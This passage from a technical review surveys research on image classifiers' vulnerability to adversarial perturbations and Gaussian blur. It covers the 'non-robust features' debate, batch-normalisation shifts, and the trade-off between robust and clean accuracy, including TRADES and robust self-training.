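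Experiments can show which case applies after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy didn't change with size, but vulnerability to PGD rose roughly as the square-root rule predicts. Unlike B7's extra pixels, copied pixels add no detail, so the researchers repeated the test with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs reduced to several sizes, and found essentially the same pattern.

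Training on PGD-attacked images weakened the effect of image size and, when it was strong enough, removed it. On the ImageNet photographs, PGD training even gave a better balance of accuracy and vulnerability at full size than at reduced sizes. High resolution is therefore a handicap under standard training, but PGD training can avoid it.

The case is suggestive but incomplete for EfficientNets. The proofs cover only ReLU networks without skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block, but EfficientNets have skip connections and use SiLU activations. The attacks in the size experiments were also very weak, at about 0.2/255. Still, the result agrees with the supernet experiments of Tang and colleagues, in which larger inputs reduced robustness with everything else fixed.

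### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Tanay and Griffin offer a geometric explanation of why training produces the large slopes that attacks exploit. Images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A classifier's decision boundary can tilt along a direction of little variation without misclassifying more images, and end up very close to all of them. In their linear classifiers, the boundary tilted most when regularisation was weak, meaning that training put little restraint on the weights. They therefore see extreme vulnerability as a symptom of overfitting.

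Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of the vulnerability comes from patterns that really do predict the label, on new images as well as old. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

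E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature correlates with the correct label on average. It is non-robust if an attacker's small perturbations can make that average correlation negative. For example, if every cat photograph contained a faint checkerboard with an amplitude of one brightness level (1/255), and every dog photograph contained its negative, the pattern would identify the animal perfectly, but an attacker with a budget of 4/255 could reverse it. Standard training uses any useful feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust.

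To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only reliable guide to the label:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Give each training image a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as calling every cat a dog.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it the new label. On CIFAR-10 the budget, spread evenly, was about two brightness levels per value.
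4. Train a new network only on the altered images with their new labels, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks to a person like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. These are the clean accuracies of the networks trained on it. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with broader categories.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
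| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harsher test because everything visible in the training images points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from the animals' shapes would call cats dogs and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come largely from the faint changes PGD made.

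Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training image so that it kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained an ordinary network on the rebuilt images. This network was substantially robust although it had never trained on an attacked image. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

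Shared features would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Among five architectures, those that learned more from a relabelled set made with ResNet-50 were also more easily fooled by attacks designed for ResNet-50.

### What the critics found

The online journal *Distill* published several replies, three of which directly concern the relabelling experiment. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether PGD might have added some robust features to the altered images. Using only ten provably robust linear features, he trained on the randomly relabelled images and reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. This should be compared with 63.3%, not the 88% he gives, which matches the Restricted ImageNet score. Leakage could therefore explain a fair part of the random-label result. When the labels followed a fixed rule, he got 6.8%, which is worse than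 guessing, and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-rule result.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and relabeled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace concludes that the labels pass on what the first network had learned, a process called distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree that this is distillation but reject it as an objection. A network that labels a horse on grass "frog" has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is useful on new images. Distillation can pass on useful features only if the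 first network relied on them.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents the most serious challenge. Nakkiran changed PGD so that it fooled one network while ten others, trained separately, still classified the image correctly. At 8/255, the altered images fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, clean accuracy was 2.5%, versus 23.7% with ordinary PGD. Some perturbations therefore contain no useful features, yet fool the network they target just as well as ordinary ones.

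Nakkiran also produced the vulnerability by overfitting alone. His images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule can separate the two classes even under very large perturbations. A network trained until it memorised the wrong labels failed under perturbations one-ninetieth the size of those the rule can withstand, but a network trained for only one pass over the data was robust.

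Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that those features would remain if the bugs were removed. Nakkiran agrees that standard PGD exploits features. Nobody in the exchange measured how much of a typical network's vulnerability each cause explains. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still treats the two separately, and uses "adversarial bugs" for blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some non-robust features may be less strange than they look, because they respond to small patterns that occur alongside recognisable ones.

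The relabelled sets came from ResNets, but EfficientNets are also trained to minimise ordinary classification loss. This training encourages the use of non-robust features in both, so some of EfficientNets' clean accuracy probably depends on them.

### Evidence from the filters

If robust networks rely on different features, their filters should differ too. Gavrikov and Keuper's *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* compared the 3×3 filters of 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with those of the same architectures trained normally. A single basic pattern accounted for 67% of the variation among the normal filters and 39% among the robust ones. Robust models also had fewer filters close to zero and less overlap between filters. In the deepest layers, many normal filters resembled a Gaussian blur, while the robust ones had more structure.

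The clearest difference was in the first layer, where almost all the robust models had many filters that simply took a weighted sum of the colour channels. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, combined with ReLU's cut-off at zero, act as thresholds that can erase a small perturbation. In their plots of one robust network's response to an attacked image, perturbations disappear from parts of the picture.

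Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) seem to find the opposite in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at increasing perturbation budgets and found that the largest weights in the first two layers grew with the budget. From this they concluded that these layers may be solely responsible for amplifying perturbations. But large weights don't show that a perturbation gets through, since a threshold after the filter can remove it. The largest weight is also the wrong measure for an L∞ attack, whose effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, as in the linear example.

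The filter evidence is weakest for ImageNet models, which are the most relevant here. Gavrikov and Keuper measured a difference between robust and ordinary filters of only 0.01 for ImageNet models, compared with 0.55 for CIFAR-10 models. They left out the first layer of the ImageNet models because its filters were larger than 3×3. Some robust models had trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts lacked, so training on attacked images may not explain every difference. A first-layer threshold would probably work less cleanly in an EfficientNet because SiLU has no sharp cut-off at zero.

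## Why does Gaussian blur defeat a classifier that is accurate on sharp images?

Gaussian blur removes fine detail, some of which networks trained on sharp photographs use to tell categories apart. Losing this detail also changes the strength of the signals inside the network, so later layers receive values unlike those in training. People recognise blurred pictures much better than these networks do, so the pictures must still contain a lot of useful information.

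The clearest figure for Gaussian blur alone comes from *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020), in which a ResNet-50 misclassified 58.1% of ImageNet-C's Gaussian-blurred images, averaged over the five severities, compared with 23.9% of clean images. AlexNet misclassified 78.7% of the blurred images. ResNet-50's corruption error, which is its error as a percentage of AlexNet's, is therefore 74 on Gaussian blur. It is 75 on defocus blur, so defocus blur is a good substitute for Gaussian blur, at least for this network.

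### What blur removes

Any image is a sum of waves, each made of light and dark stripes with their own spacing, direction and strength. The spatial frequency of a wave, f, is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels have a frequency of 0.05, and those that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25. Along a row of pixels, the highest possible frequency is 0.5, where light and dark pixels alternate.

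Gaussian blur keeps the spacing and direction of every pattern and multiplies its amplitude by

H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels keeps 82% of a pattern's amplitude at 0.05 cycles per pixel, 45% at 0.1, and 0.7% at 0.25. The fraction kept depends on the product of σ and the pattern's frequency, so doubling σ has the same effect as doubling the frequency.

H(f) never reaches zero, so in principle someone who knew σ could reverse the blur by dividing each amplitude by H(f), but stored images aren't precise enough for this. For stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel, the blur reduces a brightness variation of 50 levels to 0.36 of a level, which rounding to whole levels usually erases.

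Blur affects outlines as well as surfaces. A sharp edge contains many spatial frequencies, and without the high ones the brightness changes gradually over several pixels. A blur of σ = 2 preserves a dog's overall shape but may erase the detail in its fur and whiskers.

### How much do networks depend on fine detail?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into frequencies below and above a cut-off. A ResNet-18 classified some test images correctly from the high-frequency part, which people can barely make out, but misclassified them from the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. The paper shows eight such images, which do not establish that this is common.

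They also trained new networks on only one of the two parts and tested them on the unfiltered images. A network with ordinary training scored 85.6%, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Cut-off (cycles per pixel) | Trained on frequencies below it | Trained on frequencies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.25 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 0.375 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

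Low frequencies clearly predict the label better than fine detail does. A network trained on images with nothing above 0.125 cycles per pixel classifies 61.7% of the test images correctly. Fine detail predicts the label poorly on its own but seems to add accuracy when combined with the rest of the image. The table can't show exactly how much, because the networks trained on low frequencies were tested on images that included fine detail, and that mismatch may also have lowered their accuracy.

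An ordinary network learns to use both low and high frequencies, and Wang and colleagues found that it picks up the low ones first. They suggest that batch normalisation helps it learn the high ones, because high-frequency signals are usually weak and rescaling each channel makes them easier to learn from. EfficientNets have batch normalisation throughout, so they may be especially good at using detail that blur removes, though Wang and colleagues did not test one.

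The same holds on larger photographs. An object detector based on ResNet-50 had a mean average precision (the usual measure of detection) of 35.6%, which fell to 27.5% when Wang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the images. However, in 1,684 of the 5,000 test images, it detected some objects better without those frequencies.

### Texture or shape?

Blur smooths away fine patterns such as fur, scales and bark, so a network that recognises animals by their fur should fail on blurred images. The best-known evidence that networks rely on such patterns comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Among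 the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

Texture alone is enough to classify many ImageNet images. A network that used only 9×9-pixel patches, without information about how they fitted together, had 70.0% top-5 accuracy. However, high accuracy does not require a strong preference for texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that more accurate architectures generally have less texture bias.

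Texture bias is probably not the main reason classifiers fail under blur, because a network trained to use shape can still depend on detail that blur destroys. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of its decisions based on shape rose from 22% to 81%, and it became more robust to every distortion they tried except blur. On ImageNet-C, its corruption error rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 79.9 to 90.9 for zoom blur. Clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, which explains some of the rise, but error on all three kinds of noise fell despite this. The researchers suspect that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies, and that the network came to rely on sharp edges.

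Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original result too. They raise three objections to the design:

- The "texture" in the mixed images also carried colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matched it may not have depended on texture.
- Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture category more of the image.
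- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

They add that a forced choice measures which cue a network prefers when two conflict, not how much it needs either one. Their own test removes one kind of information at a time and measures what share of the original accuracy remains. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into 9 or 36 tiles and shuffling them.

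| | Texture weakened | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 90% | 93% | 42% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and not on texture. The result for EfficientNet fits this, but the test has weaknesses. By the researchers' measure, the filter left about half of the texture, so 89% probably overstates how well the network would do with none. The EfficientNet has 30 million parameters, which matches B5, a model that normally takes 456×456 images, but the test images were 224×224. This may be why it classified only 85.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The ResNet-50 classified 95.4% correctly, but the test pictures had been chosen using its own most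 confident predictions.

Gaussian blur harms a network whether it relies on texture or shape, because surface patterns and small outlines both depend on high frequencies. On 800 ImageNet images, Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur with σ = 2 left 35% of the texture information and 66% of the shape information, less of both than the bilateral filter left.

### Changed signals inside the network

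Blur also disturbs batch normalisation, which rescales each value z in a channel using the mean μ and standard deviation s stored from the training images:

z′ = (z − μ) / s

Suppose a channel responds to fine stripes, and its values on sharp training images had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Batch normalisation uses these stored statistics to bring the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. This example leaves out the learned scale and shift that follow. If blur reduces every value to a quarter, the mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation 0.5. Normalising with the stored statistics then gives a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. SiLU, the next activation in an EfficientNet, maps the values one standard deviation either side of that mean, −1.75 and −1.25, to −0.26 and −0.28. The channel is now almost constant, although its blurred values still differed from place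 to place before normalisation.

Schneider and colleagues measured such shifts in a ResNet-50 and found them largest in early and late layers that shrink the feature map. Within each group of corruptions, larger shifts went with higher error. This correlation doesn't show that the shifts cause the errors, since a more severe corruption also removes more information.

A better test is to replace the stored statistics with ones computed from the corrupted images. For the four standard blurs, this reduced the average error from 64.9% to 55.7%, so the stored statistics caused part of the error. For Gaussian blur, it reduced the error only from 58.1% to 57.4%. It is unclear why the new statistics help so much less with Gaussian blur, but lost detail or weights unsuited to blurred images probably matter more there than shifted statistics. ResNet-50s trained without batch normalisation had mean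 corruption errors of about 72, only slightly better than the usual 76.7, so batch normalisation is not the root cause either.

EfficientNets could suffer in one further way, because blur also changes the channel averages that squeeze-and-excitation uses. None of these experiments isolated that effect.

### The same blur at different input sizes

Enlarging a blurred 224×224 image to B7's 600×600 input also enlarges the blur, from σ = 2 pixels, for example, to σ = 2 × 600/224 ≈ 5.4 pixels.

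| Procedure | σ at B0's input | σ at B7's input |
|---|---|---|
| Blur at 224 pixels, then enlarge for B7 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Resize for each model, then blur | 2 | 2 |
| Blur at 600 pixels, then reduce for B0 | 0.75 | 2 |

The middle procedure makes the task easier for B7, because two pixels are only 0.3% of the width of its input, compared with 0.9% for B0. The other two procedures give both models the same blurred photograph, as a single out-of-focus camera would.

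Enlarging a picture keeps the same parts of the object visible but changes what reaches the network's filters, which still cover only 3×3 or 5×5 pixels. B7's training photographs could contain stripes 20 pixels apart at full amplitude. A blur of σ = 5.4 leaves such stripes with 24% of their amplitude, while a blur of σ = 2 in B0's input leaves 82%. Even without blur, an enlarged 224-pixel picture contains no real detail above about 0.19 cycles per pixel. ImageNet-C's images are already cropped to 224 pixels, so B7 at its default input size would lose some accuracy on them before any corruption.

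Testing B7 on 224×224 images avoids the enlargement but makes every object 2.7 times smaller, in pixels, than at B7's training resolution. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) explains that standard procedures already make objects look smaller in testing than in training. Random training crops cover 54% of the picture on average and the usual test crop covers about 77%, but both end up at the same input size.

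Correcting this mismatch can improve clean accuracy noticeably. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) reached 79.3% with B0 without extra data, compared with the 77.1% that Tan and Le reported, although other training differences may account for part of the gain. The mean corruption errors that Xie and colleagues measured for large EfficientNets therefore partly reflect unfamiliar object sizes. A fair comparison of B0 and B7 would involve blurring the same high-resolution photographs by the same fraction of their width, resizing them to each model's default input, and measuring clean accuracy with the same procedure without the blur.

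### People and networks under blur

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to sort clean and blurred photographs of dogs into ten breeds, with blur ranging from σ = 2 to σ = 10. They gave the same task to VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, after retraining the last layer of each for the ten breeds. People and networks did about equally well on clean images, but people were more accurate on blurred ones, even when the networks had trained on blurred images too. People and networks also made different mistakes. Under heavy distortion, networks that had not trained on blurred images assigned most pictures to one or two breeds.

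The procedure may have favoured people slightly. Each picture appeared first at its heaviest blur. A correct answer counted as correct at all lighter levels, and after a wrong answer, the picture returned later with less blur. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would therefore score 10% at the heaviest level but 41% by the fifth. A network that keeps giving the same wrong breed gains nothing from new attempts. Extra attempts can't explain a gap at the heaviest level, where everyone has had only one.

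*Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) again found people and networks nearly equal on clean images and people far ahead on distorted ones. But training on distorted images brought the networks close to human accuracy at most distortion levels, and people kept a clear lead only at the highest. Much of the gap may therefore come from experience, since people see blurred things all their lives, while a standard ImageNet network is trained mostly on sharp photographs. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) also found that training on blurred images recovers part of the lost accuracy, so blurred images must still contain some useful information.

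### How blur differs from PGD

PGD keeps nearly all of the original image and adds a faint pattern aimed at one particular model. Blur removes information from the image, and does so in the same way whichever model is being tested. It changes pixels much more than PGD does, but those changes aren't based on any model's gradients, so they don't all push the loss in the same direction.

This also makes robustness to blur easier to measure. For a given σ and image size, the blurred test set is fixed, so one pass through it gives the model's accuracy, whereas a PGD result is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case attack.

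FGSM attack patterns depend more on fine detail than photographs do. *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a preprint with experiments on a small network and EfficientNet-B3, compared pictures and FGSM patterns with blurred copies of themselves. As σ grew, the attack patterns lost their resemblance to the originals faster than the pictures did, and above about 10 pixels they barely resembled them at all. PGD builds its patterns from the same kind of gradient steps, so the same is probably true of them, but the preprint did not test PGD.

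## Must robustness cost clean accuracy?

Models that resist PGD nearly always have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, but nobody has proved that this is unavoidable for photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models with standard versions of the same architectures and found an average clean accuracy loss of 8.5 percentage points.

Robust classifiers may lose clean accuracy because the data make it impossible to be both highly accurate and robust, in which case no future method will eliminate the drop. Or a classifier that is both may exist, but finding it takes more training images or better training methods. Experiments on small images show that limited data and current methods each account for part of the drop. It is still unknown whether any of it is unavoidable.

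### A task where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
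- Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 400 and η = 0.15, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 56% of the time. Averaging all 400 features reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√400 = 0.05. The mean, 0.15y, is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

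Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.3. (These features aren't pixel values, so ε is not on the 0–255 scale.) Moving each weak feature by 0.3 towards the wrong label shifts the mean of their average to −0.15y, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The attacker can't reverse x₁, because that would take a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

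No cleverer combination of features escapes the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

When p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

Of 1,000 examples labelled +1, about 950 have x₁ = +1, and the attack gives them weak features typical of −1. Of 1,000 unaltered examples labelled −1, about 50 also have x₁ = +1 and weak features typical of −1. The attacked 950 and the unaltered 50 follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and one that labels the 50 correctly must mislabel the 950.

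More training data can't overcome this limit, because it applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. The limit depends on the strong feature, x₁, being imperfect. If p were 1, x₁ alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy.

Like this task, photographs contain useful features that small perturbations can reverse, as Ilyas and colleagues showed in their relabelling experiments. Nobody knows the equivalent of p for photographs, which is the accuracy a classifier could reach using only their robust features.

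Adversarial training may also fail to learn useful features because of its objective. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) analyses data in which more than one feature identifies the class. In this setting, learning an additional feature always lowers the clean training error but can raise the robust training error, so the adversarial objective may not favour learning it.

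### TRADES and the price of each extra point

Because clean and robust accuracy can conflict, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method that lets the user choose the balance. They start by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the label. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of

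L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the model's output for the clean image, L is the cross-entropy loss, and the maximum is over all altered images x′ within the budget. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second rewards similar outputs for the clean and altered images, whether or not the label is correct. With β = 0 this is standard training, and a larger β pushes the boundary further from the training images, even at the cost of misclassifying some of them.

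TRADES finds x′ with PGD, starting from x plus slight random noise because the second term's gradient is zero at x. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 in both training and testing, and the test used 20 steps of PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
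| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. The increase from 1 to 5 cuts boundary error from 42.3% to 31.1% but raises natural error from 13.0% to 18.3%.

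These numbers come from one network and one method, so they don't establish a limit for all classifiers. A larger network, a WideResNet with β = 6, had clean accuracy close to that of the ResNet-18 at β = 2 (84.9%), but its robust accuracy was more than eight points higher, at 56.6%. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with a budget of about 26/255, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

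### Are image classes far enough apart?

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which clean accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. Points lie along a line, and the correct label switches every ε, so every point is within ε of the other class. A classifier that follows every switch makes no clean errors but fails on every attacked point, while one that always gives the same label is wrong on half the points, attacked or not.

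In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether real images are that close together by measuring the L∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets. One of them, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives their results on the 0–255 scale, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between two training images | Smallest distance between a test and a training image |
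|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

If every pair of images from different classes is more than 2ε apart, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. One example is a classifier that stores every possible image of each class and chooses the class with the nearest image. If different classes are always at least 54/255 apart, as in CIFAR-10's training set, a cat picture perturbed by 8/255 is still at least 46/255 from any picture of another class. The original cat picture is at most 8/255 away, so the classifier still chooses "cat". Its scores also change gradually as the pixels change, which Yang and colleagues express as a limit on the rate of change.

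The distances for Restricted ImageNet would be large enough even at 4/255, the usual budget for full ImageNet. Yang and colleagues did not measure full ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include many that look alike.

They conclude from these results that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by far more than 16 levels in at least one, whatever their labels.

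Data from Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task would pass the same test, even though accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict in that task. In a sample of 60,000 points with d = 400 and η = 0.15, the closest two points with opposite labels would almost certainly be at least 2 apart, far more than the 0.6 required for ε = 0.3. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the task's classes aren't truly separated, because normal distributions extend without limit, but no sample of realistic size would reveal this. They also acknowledge that their own measurements, made on finite datasets, don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images.

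Training may not find an accurate and robust classifier even if one exists. The nearest-member classifier needs every possible image of each class. If it has only the training images, the one closest to a new cat picture, pixel by pixel, may be a dog. As a proof of concept, Yang and colleagues built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) adds that even fairly narrow networks can robustly fit separated training points if the perturbations are small enough compared with the gaps between the points. However, fitting the training points doesn't ensure accuracy on new ones.

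Human vision is better evidence that robustness and accuracy are compatible. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out that people can't see typical perturbations, so they classify images both accurately and robustly. But Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. Human vision therefore shows that robustness is compatible with human accuracy, but not necessarily with the highest accuracy networks reach.

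### Does the cost come from too little data?

Robust learning can need much more data than ordinary learning. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes described by d features. Each feature's mean has a size of about 1 and opposite signs in the two classes. The features also have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of about d^(1/4), ignoring constants. One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy can take about ε²√d examples.

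The difference comes from noise in the learned weights. Suppose a linear classifier's weights are the average of n training examples, each multiplied by its label. Each weight equals the true mean plus noise of about d^(1/4)/√n. This noise mostly cancels in the score of a clean test example, but it increases ε·Σ|wᵢ|, the most an attacker can lower the score. To keep this below the score, ε·d^(1/4)/√n must be below about 1, so n must exceed about ε²√d.

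With ε = 0.25 and means of about 1, this comes to 24 examples for an input the size of B0's and 65 for one the size of B7's, up to an unknown constant factor. These numbers only illustrate how the requirement grows, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better on this task.

They also show that other data need not have this problem. If every feature is either +1 or −1, rounding each one to the nearer value removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. MNIST images are mostly pure black and white, which may explain why robustness reduces clean accuracy so little there. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, an adversarially trained network had 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images.

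A theoretical result from September 2026 seems to contradict the need for extra data. It uses the VC dimension, v, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For ordinary error, about v/ε² examples, plus a term for the desired confidence, are enough to come within ε of the lowest error in the family, whatever the distribution. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that the same number, up to a constant, is enough for robust error. This is a large improvement, since *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) also proves a bound proportional to the VC dimension.

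Both conclusions can hold because the general guarantee covers the hardest distributions, while Schmidt and colleagues chose one on which ordinary learning is very easy. Linear classifiers with d features have a VC dimension of about d, so the general guarantee already requires far more than √d examples. It also ensures only that robust error approaches the lowest in the family. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues with p = 0.95, reaching that error would still mean 95% clean accuracy.

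Aiming for protection against nearly all perturbations, instead of every one, can also reduce the data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that this weaker goal can be met with no more data than ordinary learning requires. However, it offers limited protection against PGD, which searches for the perturbations that still fool the model.

None of these results explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues address this with a linear model that predicts a number from three features. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 2.

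1. The training set contains one example, (0, 0, 1), with the value 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares: 0, 0 and 2. Only the first weight is wrong, by 1.
2. Add a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct value, 1. The smallest weights that fit both are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The first two are now both wrong by 0.5.
3. Suppose that in new data the first two features vary independently around zero, with variances of 1 and 10. The average squared error has risen from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

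A correctly labelled example made the model worse because there were too few other examples to correct the second weight. Attacked copies of training images can have the same effect, and examples that determine all three weights would remove it. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as the labelled training set grew.

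Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but began to reduce it as the number of images grew. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and others that, for small perturbations, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training can first grow and then shrink as data increase. The two experiments may have measured different parts of that curve.

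The most direct test adds unlabelled training images. In robust self-training, a standard model labels the extra images, then a new model trains on these and the original training set with a loss that includes attacked images. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images, ten times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and tested WideResNets against 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
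|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

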